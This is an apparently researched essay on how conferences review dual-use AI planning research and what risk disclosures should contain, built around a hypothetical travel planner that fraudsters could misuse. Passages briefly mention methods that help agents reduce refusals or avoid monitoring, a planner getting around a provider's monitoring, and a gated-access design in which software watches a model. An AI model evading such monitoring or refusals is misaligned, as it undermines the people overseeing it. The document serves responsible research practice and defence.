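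A reviewer can also flag the paper for an ethics expert. The form lists eight kinds of major concern, but dual use isn't one of them. A planner built for hacking would fit "safety and security", and one that could help a fraudster would fit "deception and harassment". A reviewer worried about a government using the planner to watch its critics could choose "human rights", which includes surveillance.

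NeurIPS asks reviewers to consult an expert only when they are unsure about a concern that would justify rejection if correct. They shouldn't lower the paper's score while they wait for the expert's reply. If the problem is already clear, they should raise it with the area chair, who oversees the paper's review. One of NeurIPS's examples is a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". The reviewer must then judge whether the authors should fix this before publication or the paper should be rejected and submitted elsewhere.

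Under these rules, a group might read the checklist, decide that its general-purpose planner has no direct path to harm, and leave out any discussion of misuse. A reviewer might then treat that omission as a clear ethical failing. NeurIPS could fix this by telling reviewers to apply the same direct-path test as authors. Until it does, the group would be wise to include two or three sentences about misuse, since they should not count against the paper and leaving them out might lead to rejection.

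### Ethics reviewers and the final decision

In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each. The main round ran from 6 to 20 July, and urgent requests could arrive between 22 July and 13 August. Ethics reviewers tell a paper's regular reviewers and chairs about risks and suggest ways to reduce them. The paper's authors see these comments without the reviewers' names and can reply. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers. If a paper is accepted, its authors can decide whether to publish the ethics review.

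An ethics reviewer could suggest that the authors compare the planner with the best public one on tasks that resemble fraud, leave their planner's approval steps on by default, or delay releasing the code. The comparison might be too much work for the few weeks available. NeurIPS doesn't let authors upload a revised paper while reviewers are discussing it, but authors can promise changes and report new results in their reply.

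At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can't reject a paper. The area chair and a more senior colleague normally decide whether to accept it, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the reviewing process, can reject it on ethical grounds, however good the science is. NeurIPS says such rejections are rare. When they have happened, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

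The planner paper could go through review in several ways:

| Situation | Who deals with it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The paper discusses fraud and explains why it adds little risk | Technical reviewers | An ordinary decision on the paper's merits |
| The paper says nothing about misuse | Technical reviewer and area chair | Acceptance with a request for changes, or rejection with encouragement to submit elsewhere |
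| A reviewer can't tell whether the risk is serious | Ethics reviewers, then the chairs | Acceptance, possibly with advice on reducing the risk, or rejection if the concern proves serious |
| The paper grossly violates the Code of Ethics | Program chairs | Rejection, possibly with an invitation to revise and resubmit |
| Someone reports a violation after publication | NeurIPS | An investigation, and possibly loss of the paper's published status |

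Losing published status would embarrass the group, but anyone who already had the planner could keep using it. These penalties work mainly by giving researchers a reason to think about misuse beforehand. They have much less effect on a company that can announce a planner on its own website.

### A different threshold at ACL Rolling Review

The group might instead submit the paper to a language technology conference that uses ACL Rolling Review for peer review. ACL Rolling Review is more tolerant of a missing ethics section than NeurIPS is. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* explain that the section isn't mandatory and that many reviewers wrongly flag papers for leaving it out. A reviewer can mention the omission to the editor handling the paper, but should request a full ethics review only for a specific ethical issue. Failing to mention fraud wouldn't by itself send the planner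 paper to an ethics reviewer at either venue, but NeurIPS, unlike ACL Rolling Review, treats the omission as a clear ethical concern.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language, and note that these norms change. Like marginal risk, this definition compares risk with a baseline, but the baseline is what other researchers usually do rather than the tools a fraudster already has.

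The two baselines can lead to different judgements. If researchers publish new planners every week, another one is well within the norms, even if it is the first that works well with open-weight models. A series of such papers could greatly raise the fraudster's success rate without any of them looking unusual, which is the problem Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to consider. But a norm is much easier to check than an uplift, because a reviewer who knows the field can recognise an unusual paper in an afternoon but can't run the thousands of tests needed to measure uplift.

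Ethics chairs look at flagged papers first and send them to ethics reviewers only if necessary. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* advise conferences to set aside at least two to three weeks for this and to enforce a strict deadline for flagging papers. This screening should save ethics reviewers' time, but a technical reviewer and an ethics chair must both notice a planner's risk before an ethics reviewer considers it.

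### How well impact statements have worked

The best evidence on what authors write when a conference asks about misuse comes from NeurIPS 2020, the first year it required a broader impact statement. NeurIPS told authors in the call for papers to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out that the instructions were short and confusing. NeurIPS said on one page that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

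NeurIPS required a separate statement on societal impacts for one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports that the organisers found authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these issues. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors then had to state whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts". NeurIPS introduced its Code of Ethics in April 2023 (*2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, NeurIPS, 2024).

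Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers in 2020. The average statement was 169 words, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

About 10% of NeurIPS papers effectively opted out of writing a statement. The rate was 25% for theory, 24% for optimisation and 2% for applications, which seems reasonable because a mathematical proof usually has less obvious uses than a medical tool. More surprisingly, three-quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could skip it.

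The statements were more positive than negative. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" averaged 1.3, and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without these words. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used it. Authors can describe misuse in other words, but with a count this low, most probably weren't thinking about people like the fraudster.

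Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents into themes:

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency and reliability ranked near the top, and authors usually presented them as benefits. In a planner, both would also help someone commit fraud, so a statement could mention the relevant properties without identifying the potential misuse.

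Nanayakkara and colleagues found some recurring ways of handling misuse. Some statements described benefits at length and ended with a brief caveat. One warned that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses, then added, "Our work is no exception." This is true, but readers can't tell from it whether the paper is more worrying than any other paper on reinforcement learning.

Other authors argued that their work only improved on existing methods and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. This marginal-risk argument could be a good one, but a single sentence can't establish it without a comparison with existing tools.

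In about a quarter of the statements, authors said or implied that particular groups, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers, should deal with possible harms. In another 7%, authors made recommendations without saying who should carry them out. If the planner paper called only for "appropriate safeguards", a model provider, a bank and a person downloading the code could each assume that someone else was responsible.

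Some of these weaknesses come from how little time authors spent on their statements. Both studies cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020. The large majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked for outside help. Authors also had little reason to do more, because NeurIPS set no standard of quality. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, but since 2021 a discussion of harm in the main text has, which leaves less room for results.

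Neither study can show whether the requirement reduced misuse or changed what researchers chose to work on. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought most authors had written their statements near the end of their projects, partly because the announcement came when much of the work was well advanced. It was also the requirement's first year, so authors had few examples to follow. Authors might do better now that the guidance is longer and people have seen language models misused. But Ashurst and colleagues note that the switch to a checklist made this harder to track, because authors no longer have to put their discussion in one labelled place.

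### When one sentence is enough

In 2020, NeurIPS told authors that if their work had no foreseeable effect on society, they could write, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." ICML has since offered a standard sentence in its paper template too, but authors who use it acknowledge that their work may have many consequences and state that none needs special mention.

There is a good case for letting authors use a standard sentence instead of discussing specific harms. Most machine-learning papers have no specific path to harm, and making their authors invent one produces paragraphs that few people read. If every paper on optimisation warns about military use, readers are less likely to notice a serious warning in a paper on hacking agents. A standard sentence also saves time for thousands of authors and reviewers, and it is more honest than a vague warning the authors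 don't believe.

The drawback is that researchers decide whether their own work needs a serious answer, though they have the most to lose from giving one. The same sentence can appear in a mathematical proof and in a paper on an agent that writes persuasive messages, and a busy reviewer may not check whether it fits. Ball and Hackemann, who want papers to discuss risks more seriously, would have reason to object. The researchers who built the planner for travel might also choose the sentence in good faith, because they never considered fraud.

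A conference could require a reason and still keep most of the time savings. NeurIPS already does this on its checklist, where authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" should explain why their work has no societal impact. "We prove a bound on search time and release no software" is a good reason, but "Our planner is general-purpose" is not, because its generality is what makes it useful to a fraudster. For most papers, the reason takes a few seconds to write, and it gives the reviewer something specific to disagree with.

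### Kaffee and colleagues' survey and checklist

Kaffee and colleagues wanted a checklist that dealt directly with dual use. Between April and June 2022, they surveyed people who work on language technology to find out what the checklist should contain. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey, and the analysis uses only their responses. Most worked at universities, and nearly all were in Europe or North America.

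The respondents worried about misuse more than they acted on it:

- 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research.
- 46% said they thought about it often or always.
- 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, which was the most common answer.
- 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, the most common precaution.
- 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

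These figures are rough because only 48 people responded. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 77% would be about 12 points either way, and this sample wasn't random. Some sceptics did finish the survey, including one who wrote, "Please don't ruin science." But Kaffee and colleagues note that people interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish it, so concern in the whole field may be lower.

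Choosing a task that is hard to misuse doesn't help much with planners. One respondent preferred niche tasks that "hopefully" couldn't be generalised, but developers of planners usually want a method that works on as many tasks as possible.

Respondents mostly considered misuse when choosing a project and when writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues therefore designed their checklist for use at the start of a project and before publication. The table gives the checklist's eight questions in shortened form, with answers the university group might give.

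| Question | Likely answer for the travel planner | Would it catch the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did you state the intended use of what you created? | Yes, booking trips and similar office work | No, because a fraudster can ignore the intended use |
| 2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes, if they supply the right tools | Yes, but it would catch most general-purpose agents too |
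| 3. Could it have military applications? | Yes, such as scheduling supply lorries | Partly, because many military uses aren't malicious |
| 4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups? | Yes, depending on the operator | Yes, but without showing how likely this is |
| 5. Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation? | Yes, by keeping a false story consistent | Yes; this comes closest to the fraud |
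| 6. Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Perhaps not | No, but it might lead the group to get help |
| 7. Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Perhaps not | No; it tests the institution |
| 8. Did your institution's ethics board review and approve the work for dual use? | Probably not | Only if the board considers harm to society |

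Questions 2 to 5 would all make authors think about malicious operators, which a general question about "impacts" is less likely to do. But they cover only whether misuse is possible, so the answers would be the same for a paper that makes a minor improvement to a planner and one that makes a major improvement. A question about marginal risk, meaning how much a paper adds to the existing risk, would distinguish the two.

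The checklist also has no question about crime. Several respondents had mentioned it, but Kaffee and colleagues left it out because it seemed too broad and they thought the other questions covered it. Those questions do cover fraud, which is a kind of manipulation, but they cover hacking less well. CheckMate's developers, for example, would probably answer "yes" to the question on military use of their penetration-testing planner, but no question covers whether someone could use it to break into a hospital's computers. A revised checklist for agents should include a question about cyberattacks.

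Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point and acknowledge that critics think such lists let people shift responsibility to others. The last three questions do carry this risk, because a researcher can truthfully report that nobody offered training and that the ethics board didn't look at the work, then publish anyway. Still, if many authors gave those answers, conferences would have good evidence that universities weren't helping their researchers.

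### Review before the work is done

Most university ethics boards exist to protect research participants. Kaffee and colleagues point out that in machine learning, these boards usually review projects with human subjects or annotators and rarely consider effects on society. If the university group tests its planner only on simulated websites, the project may never go to a board, even though the board would review a harmless survey of office workers' travel preferences.

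Bernstein and colleagues proposed the Ethics and Society Review in 2021 and tried it at Stanford University. Applicants for certain grants had to complete the review before they could receive the money. It covered dual use, including the possibility that "motivated actors", such as an authoritarian government interested in mass surveillance, would take over a technology. Kaffee and colleagues report that the review influenced applicants' proposals in the trial.

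An early review can change parts of a project that a conference review can't. Before a research group builds its planner, a panel could ask the group to make the agent stop when a task is impossible, test whether the planner makes a model refuse less often, or budget for a comparison on harmful tasks. These changes take little work at the start, but after submission they could take months, and the students who wrote the code may have left.

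The panel also has leverage because it reviews projects before they receive funding. If a conference reviewer asks for a change, researchers could submit the same paper elsewhere. But a university panel has no power over companies that fund their own planners, and researchers with other sources of funding could avoid it.

The panel's main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how well the planner will work. A proposal to "improve long-horizon planning" could improve results by 2 percentage points or 20. Kaffee and colleagues observe that researchers can often identify harms more clearly once they have produced something. It is therefore sensible to review a planner briefly at the start and, if the results are much better than expected, again before anyone releases the code. The first review could also take place at pre-registration, when researchers publish their plans before running a study.

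### What carries over from the life sciences

Biologists have argued about dual-use research for much longer than AI researchers have. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. A few years later, others altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The researchers defended the work as preparation for future pandemics, while critics thought it created a new danger for little benefit. Publication of the H5N1 papers was restricted for several months. The US government later paused funding for some research of this kind and lifted the pause in 2017, after introducing a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

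Lists make this sort of oversight manageable. A US policy from 2012 required extra review for federally funded projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as those that make an agent easier to spread or more resistant to treatment. Most biologists could quickly see that the policy didn't apply to them. The government has since revised its rules, and an executive order in May 2025 called for another revision.

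Lists of dangerous biological agents have no good equivalent for planners. A virus can make people ill whatever its owner intends, but a planner does nothing until someone gives it a goal, a model and tools. A list that included planners in general would cover an office worker's booking software. A list of powerful language models would be easier to write but would be out of date within months as new models appeared.

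A list of experiments that need extra review transfers a little better to agent research. Making a virus resistant to treatment is loosely similar to helping an agent avoid refusals or monitoring, and a conference could reasonably require extra review of the method and code in such cases. But a planner is useful to a fraudster because it makes fewer mistakes on long tasks. Most research on agents aims for this, so listing it would send a large share of the field to ethics reviewers, who each have about two weeks to review five papers.

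Enforcement also differs between biology and AI. Governments pay for much of the research on dangerous pathogens and can attach conditions to the money, while private companies pay for most of the work on leading AI models. Officials can also inspect the specialised laboratories and materials that biologists need, but someone can copy a planner in seconds and run it in a country with different rules.

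Even in biology, a list doesn't remove the need for judgement. US guidelines asked scientists to consider many kinds of damage, in both realistic scenarios and very unlikely but credible ones. Working biologists found this hard to apply. Ethics reviewers would have the same trouble if a conference asked them to consider every "plausible" misuse of a planner.

A conference could still borrow the idea of a short trigger list. It might require specialist review for planners built to attack computer systems, planners tested on deceiving people, and methods that reduce refusals or help agents avoid monitoring. This would affect few papers and give authors a clear rule. The travel planner wouldn't meet any of these criteria, so the group and its ordinary reviewers would still have to recognize without the list's help that the fraudster could use it.

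## What a disclosure of potential risks should contain

Once the university group recognises that a fraudster could use its travel planner, it has to decide what to tell readers. A risk disclosure is the part of a paper that states how the work could cause harm. Many recent papers on agent planning and controllability disclose very little, though a few include disclosures that are both short and specific.

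### What recent papers disclose

Eleven papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of current practice, but they aren't a random sample. Some came from a list of suggestions, and the rest were hand-picked from the results of four searches worded to find risk statements and mentions of misuse. Papers with such statements are over-represented, so the sample can't show how common those statements are in the field.

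Several papers mention misuse without explaining how it would happen. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain, action by action, why a plan is valid, while a separate program checked each step. This raised the share of valid plans from 28% to 94% on BlocksWorld for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. They warn that people could use better planning for "strategic manipulation or multi-step malicious behavior", but don't describe who might do this or what they would need. As mitigations, they recommend external verification, human oversight and usage safeguards. Their checking program tests whether a plan works, whatever its purpose, so this kind of verification would prevent accidents but could also help a malicious operator fix a harmful plan.

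The same disclosure warns that relying too heavily on these plans could lead to failures. This warning would have been more useful if it had cited the paper's results. After training, Llama-3-8B still produced invalid plans for 21% of delivery problems and 36% of problems in a version of BlocksWorld with disguised names.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built SteerEval, a benchmark that tests how well people can steer a model's personality, sentiment and wording. It covers single replies, not agents that use tools. In their ethics statement, they write that the benchmark's extensible pipeline "implies misuse risk", and two sentences later that they expect no significant ethical or societal impacts. Both could be true if misuse is possible but the benchmark adds little to the risk. They don't argue this in the statement, but their results give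 it some support. Ordinary prompts steered the models better overall than methods that changed the models' internal activity. On one model, prompts averaged 3.12 out of 4, while the other methods averaged at most 2.56. Someone who wants a manipulative chatbot can therefore already get much of the available control by writing a prompt.

Other papers are much more thorough about accidents. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes down short facts after each attempt at a task and uses them to plan the next one. The ethics appendix makes ten points, including a clear explanation of how a false fact could spoil later plans. Only one point deals mainly with misuse, and it gives no example. The researchers also tested a filter that successfully rejected false facts, such as a claim that a dangerous square in a game was safe, but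 it was stronger than the filter their agent normally uses. The appendix doesn't mention this test.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) gives the example of people misusing agents to carry out harmful sequences of actions, such as facilitating self-harm. To mitigate this, it proposes translating ambiguous requests into a formal language. This should reduce misunderstandings, but a malicious operator would also benefit from stating his goal precisely.

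Two papers are more specific about how harm could happen. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, acknowledges that people could use its automatic method for writing hostile test cases to probe agents already in use. The benchmark therefore uses simulated tools and leaves out real login details, private data and working attack code. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* names harmful long-term objectives, unsafe combinations of tools and exploitation of the evaluator that scores plans.

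The remaining five papers don't discuss misuse in their disclosures:

- *OntoPlan* (2026), on planning for robots, answers "not applicable" to the question about societal impacts because its experiments took place only in symbolic test environments. But other people can use a method outside the environment where its developers tested it.
- *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) gives the same answer because it is foundational research on algorithms.
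- *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, claims no direct societal impact, then suggests that people could use it to test whether agents obey safety constraints.
- *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) warns readers not to treat its scores as general measures of safety or capability. This is useful advice about the benchmark, but it doesn't concern malicious users.
- *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for agents that create their own tools, still has the conference template's instructions where its impact statement should be.

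| Paper | Names misuse | Names accidents | Explains how misuse could happen | Offers a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | General advice |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | General advice |
| Holt and colleagues | Briefly | In detail | No | Mostly for accidents |
| *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* | Yes | Yes | One example | For ambiguous requests |
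| *LPS-Bench* | Yes | No | Yes | Specific omissions |
| *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other five | No | No | No | No |

The biggest gap is in evidence, since none of these papers measured how much its own work would help someone complete a harmful task. Omitting that experiment is often reasonable because most planner papers don't need it, but the disclosure should state that it wasn't done.

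### Eight parts of a useful disclosure

A disclosure should help a reader judge how much risk the work adds and what anyone can do about it. For a planner, it should do the following:

1. State the intended use. This doesn't restrict anyone, but it tells readers which tests are relevant and which uses the developers never considered.

2. Say what the method makes easier, and for whom. "Better planning" is too broad, because the benefit depends on the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on tasks of different lengths. The average score, which gave credit for partial progress, fell from 0.90 on short code-editing tasks to 0.44 on the longest ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A planner for long tasks has much more room to help with code. Who benefits also depends on cost. Verma and colleagues ran their experiments on two gaming graphics cards, which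 a small group could afford.

3. Describe a plausible path to harm and the other resources it requires. A reviewer can then disagree with a particular step, and a model provider or bank can see where it might intervene.

4. Compare the method with what people can already use. Without this comparison, a reader can't estimate the marginal uplift.

5. Describe the harm when the method fails. Legitimate users suffer most of this harm, and a better planner may fail in new ways. With the planner in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, agents made fewer bad early choices, so the remaining failures mostly came from searching too little, going in circles or stopping too soon. Alrashedy and colleagues also warn that people may struggle to put complicated preferences into words, which can lead their system to extract the wrong constraints.

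6. Give the evidence, or say that there is none. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish researchers who looked for a problem and found nothing from researchers who never looked. Tests on harmless tasks can be cheap. The first 1,322 usable runs in *Beyond pass@1* cost $4.26 in total.

7. List what the researchers are releasing and withholding. A description of an algorithm, working code and trained weights help different people.

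8. Name the uncertainty most likely to change the conclusion. This tells later researchers what to test first and when the assessment may be out of date.

The disclosure can be in more than one place. The checklists in *SAM* (2026), on memory for long tasks, and *HTAA* (2026), on planning with large sets of tools, refer readers to appendices that discuss dual use or misuse. An appendix leaves room for detail, but the public code should link to it, because people who download a planner may never open the paper.

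### Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk sheet

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a sheet for researchers to complete about existential risks, such as human extinction. In one part, researchers explain how their work would reduce these risks, which hazards it affects, and whether its results are fragile or depend on people being reliable. In another, they state whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general capabilities.

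The question about capabilities is especially useful for research on planning. The sheet lists planning, reasoning and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so the university group would have to admit that its paper advances them. The sheet also includes a question about how the researchers' own work could hasten existential risks. An ordinary disclosure could similarly include the best argument that the paper increases risk.

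But the group could complete the sheet honestly without mentioning the fraudster, because it has no separate questions about who might misuse a method, what tools they already have, or what the researchers are releasing. The sheet also concerns existential risk, and a fraud that costs people their savings falls far short of that. The eight parts above cover these more ordinary harms, but not how a paper might affect AI development over many years. Researchers who claim that their planner reduces existential risk should therefore use both the sheet and the eight parts.

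### Two disclosures for one planner

Suppose the university group's planner turns a written request into constraints and removes any action that breaks them. A vague disclosure might read:

> Our planner makes AI agents more reliable and could benefit many industries. Malicious actors could misuse it, as they could any powerful technology. It may also make mistakes. We encourage responsible use and appropriate safeguards.

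A specific one, with invented results, might read:

> We built the planner for office tasks such as booking travel. It makes an agent follow written constraints over long tasks, so it could also help a small fraud group tell a consistent story over many messages. The group would still need a language model that doesn't refuse, messaging accounts and a way to receive money. On 600 harmless tasks, agents completed 61% with our planner and 57% with the best public one (95% interval for the gain: −2 to 10 points). We did not test harmful tasks or measure refusals. In 18 of the 600 tasks, the planner recorded a constraint wrongly and then enforced the mistake. We are releasing the planner's code, but not the messaging tools from our customer-service test. The code requires approval before payment by default, but users can switch this off. The planner might help weaker open-weight models more than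 the one we tested.

| Vague version | Specific version | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Could benefit many industries" | Office tasks such as booking travel | Readers can check whether the experiments match the intended use. |
| "Malicious actors could misuse it" | A small fraud group could keep its story consistent | A reviewer can judge whether this is plausible. |
| Nothing | The group also needs a model, accounts and a way to receive money | Providers and banks can see where they could stop the fraud. |
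| Nothing | 61% compared with 57%, and the interval | Readers can see that the gain may be zero or as large as 10 points. |
| Nothing | No tests of harmful tasks or refusals | Nobody will mistake a missing test for a reassuring result. |
| "May also make mistakes" | Wrong constraints in 18 of 600 tasks | The office worker knows to check the constraints before her agent pays. |
| "Appropriate safeguards" | Approval is on by default, but users can switch it off; the messaging tools stay private | Readers know what the group has done and that a fraudster can undo part of it. |
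| Nothing | Weaker open-weight models might benefit more | Later researchers know what to test first. |

The specific version doesn't show that the planner is safe. A reviewer might reasonably ask for more tasks, because a gain of 10 points would matter more than a gain of 4. But the vague version gives the reviewer nothing to question. It would be equally true of CheckMate or a spreadsheet program, and a disclosure that general needs more work.

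### When a paper adds no specific risk

Sometimes the right disclosure is that a method has "no specific risk beyond that of the base model", meaning the language model it starts from. An agent may already be able to help with fraud, for example, and the claim is only that the new method doesn't make this easier. This differs from claiming that the work has no effect on society.

*Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (Tuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how the claim that a method adds no new risks can be wrong. The paper describes a model trained to accept separate settings for safety and helpfulness, so that a scientist could ask for a more helpful answer and a child could get a safer one. Its ethics section argues that because training used only material the model had generated itself, it introduced no new ethical problems and left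 the model's limitations "virtually the same" as the original model's.

The source of the training material doesn't settle whether a method adds risk, because training can still make a model do new things. In one study, researchers compared pairs of answers where one had a higher safety setting, and checked whether that answer also received a higher safety score. With the original model and ordinary prompts, it did 48% of the time, about what chance would produce. After one kind of training, it did 73% of the time, or 62% when they used separate scoring models that had played no part in training. A user could therefore turn safety down more effectively than before.

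A better case would be an update that makes an existing public planner use 8% less memory and changes nothing else. The group could write:

> The update returned the same plans as the current public version on all 1,000 test problems and sent the language model identical requests. It uses 8% less memory and is no easier to install. We know of no specific risk beyond that of the base model and the existing planner.

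The update produces identical plans, so it doesn't make an agent more capable on those problems. The requests to the model are also identical, so the update shouldn't change how often the model refuses. The small saving in memory is unlikely to give many more people access. If the update instead let the planner run on a cheap laptop, or halved the cost of each attempt, the group would need to consider who could then afford to use it.

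For the paper on hierarchical planning, a comparison with existing planners would support this claim better than the label "foundational".

### What to release

If researchers publish the full code, other people can check the results, find mistakes and build on the work. Full release doesn't hinder deliberate misuse, although safe defaults may prevent accidents among people who never change them. It is probably the best choice for the travel planner, because the planner's measured gain is small and its main users are ordinary people. The researchers can still leave out test material that has little to do with booking trips, such as the messaging tools.

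Withholding code prevents less misuse when the paper describes the system in detail. Holt and colleagues answered "no" when their conference's checklist asked whether they included source code, and gave no safety reason. But they published their prompts, algorithms and settings, so a competent programmer could probably rebuild the system. Honest researchers would have to spend time rebuilding it, and may introduce small differences that make results hard to compare. Withholding the code would stop a fraudster only if he could neither program nor get a coding agent to do the work.

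Researchers can also release the planner without its domain-specific action libraries, which describe what an agent can do in a particular field. A penetration-testing planner could come with actions for a simulated warehouse instead of actions for attack tools. Other researchers could then test the algorithm, but they couldn't reproduce the security results without writing their own library. That requirement would hinder an attacker with little security knowledge more than an expert. The protection may not last long, because language models can help write such libraries, though Verma and colleagues note that it is still difficult to generate accurate formal descriptions with these models. Withholding the libraries would do little to prevent misuse of the travel planner, since a fraudster needs only ordinary messaging tools.

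In a staged release, researchers publish the paper first and the code later, or give a few trusted people early access. Reproducibility suffers during the delay, but an independent group could check the main results in private. Staging is worthwhile if someone has a specific job to do in the meantime, such as fixing a weakness or adding a monitor. The researchers should announce what has to happen before the next stage, because a delay with no stated purpose can easily become permanent.

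Verified access restricts use to people with suitable credentials. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes it for language models' answers. A classifier would decide whether an answer belongs to a risky category, such as advanced virology, and the system would then check whether the user has credentials for that category. In a first version, most answers would require no credentials, while high-risk ones would require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. In borderline cases, the model would continue, but the system would keep a detailed log.

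The aim is to stop people from splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. The system would require credentials for any question that needs advanced virology, even if the question seemed harmless. Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, a small part of the model would learn only from examples in the risky category, and a gate would open whenever the model needed that part. Software outside the model would monitor the gate and block the answer if it opened for a user without permission. Wybitul hasn't tested the design and describes it as a first step.

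Gating access would be hard to apply to planning. Virology is a fairly distinct subject, but an agent plans during almost every long task, so a gate for planning would have to let nearly everyone through. A fraudster's messages might also resemble ordinary customer service. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a fraudster, and a classifier catches 90% of fraudsters but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. Among a million users, it would catch 90 fraudsters and flag about 10,000 honest people. Wybitul acknowledges loss of privacy, unequal access and extra friction from errors like these.

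Verified access is more practical for a penetration-testing planner that researchers host on their own servers. Approved researchers could repeat the experiments, and the hosts could log their work and withdraw access. Independent researchers and small firms without a recognised institution might be unable to check the results. Verified access would hinder outsiders who can't build their own planner, but credentials only confirm identity, so an approved user could still have bad intentions. If approved users can download the code, they could also share it.

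### Whether details help attackers

A disclosure should be detailed, even though the detail could give a malicious reader ideas. The paper's methods section already explains how to build the planner, and its results section shows which planner works best, so a fraudster gains nothing from also reading that he needs a messaging account. A vague disclosure would hide very little from him and would make it harder for reviewers and people who reuse the code to understand the risk.

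Some details, such as a list of which models refuse least often or a working prompt for fraud, could save an attacker a lot of effort. Researchers can describe the type of attacker, the type of task and the resources required without publishing prompts, targets or settings. *LPS-Bench* similarly explains how people might misuse its test cases but leaves out working attack code. Before publication, researchers could ask a colleague in security to read the disclosure alongside the paper and point out anything the disclosure would let an attacker do that the rest of the paper wouldn't.

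Evidence of a risk is sometimes dangerous to publish. If the university group discovered that its planner could reliably get around a provider's monitoring, it should send the details to the provider first. The public disclosure could still state that the group had found a weakness, say in general terms how serious it is, and name the provider's contact for researchers who need to verify it.
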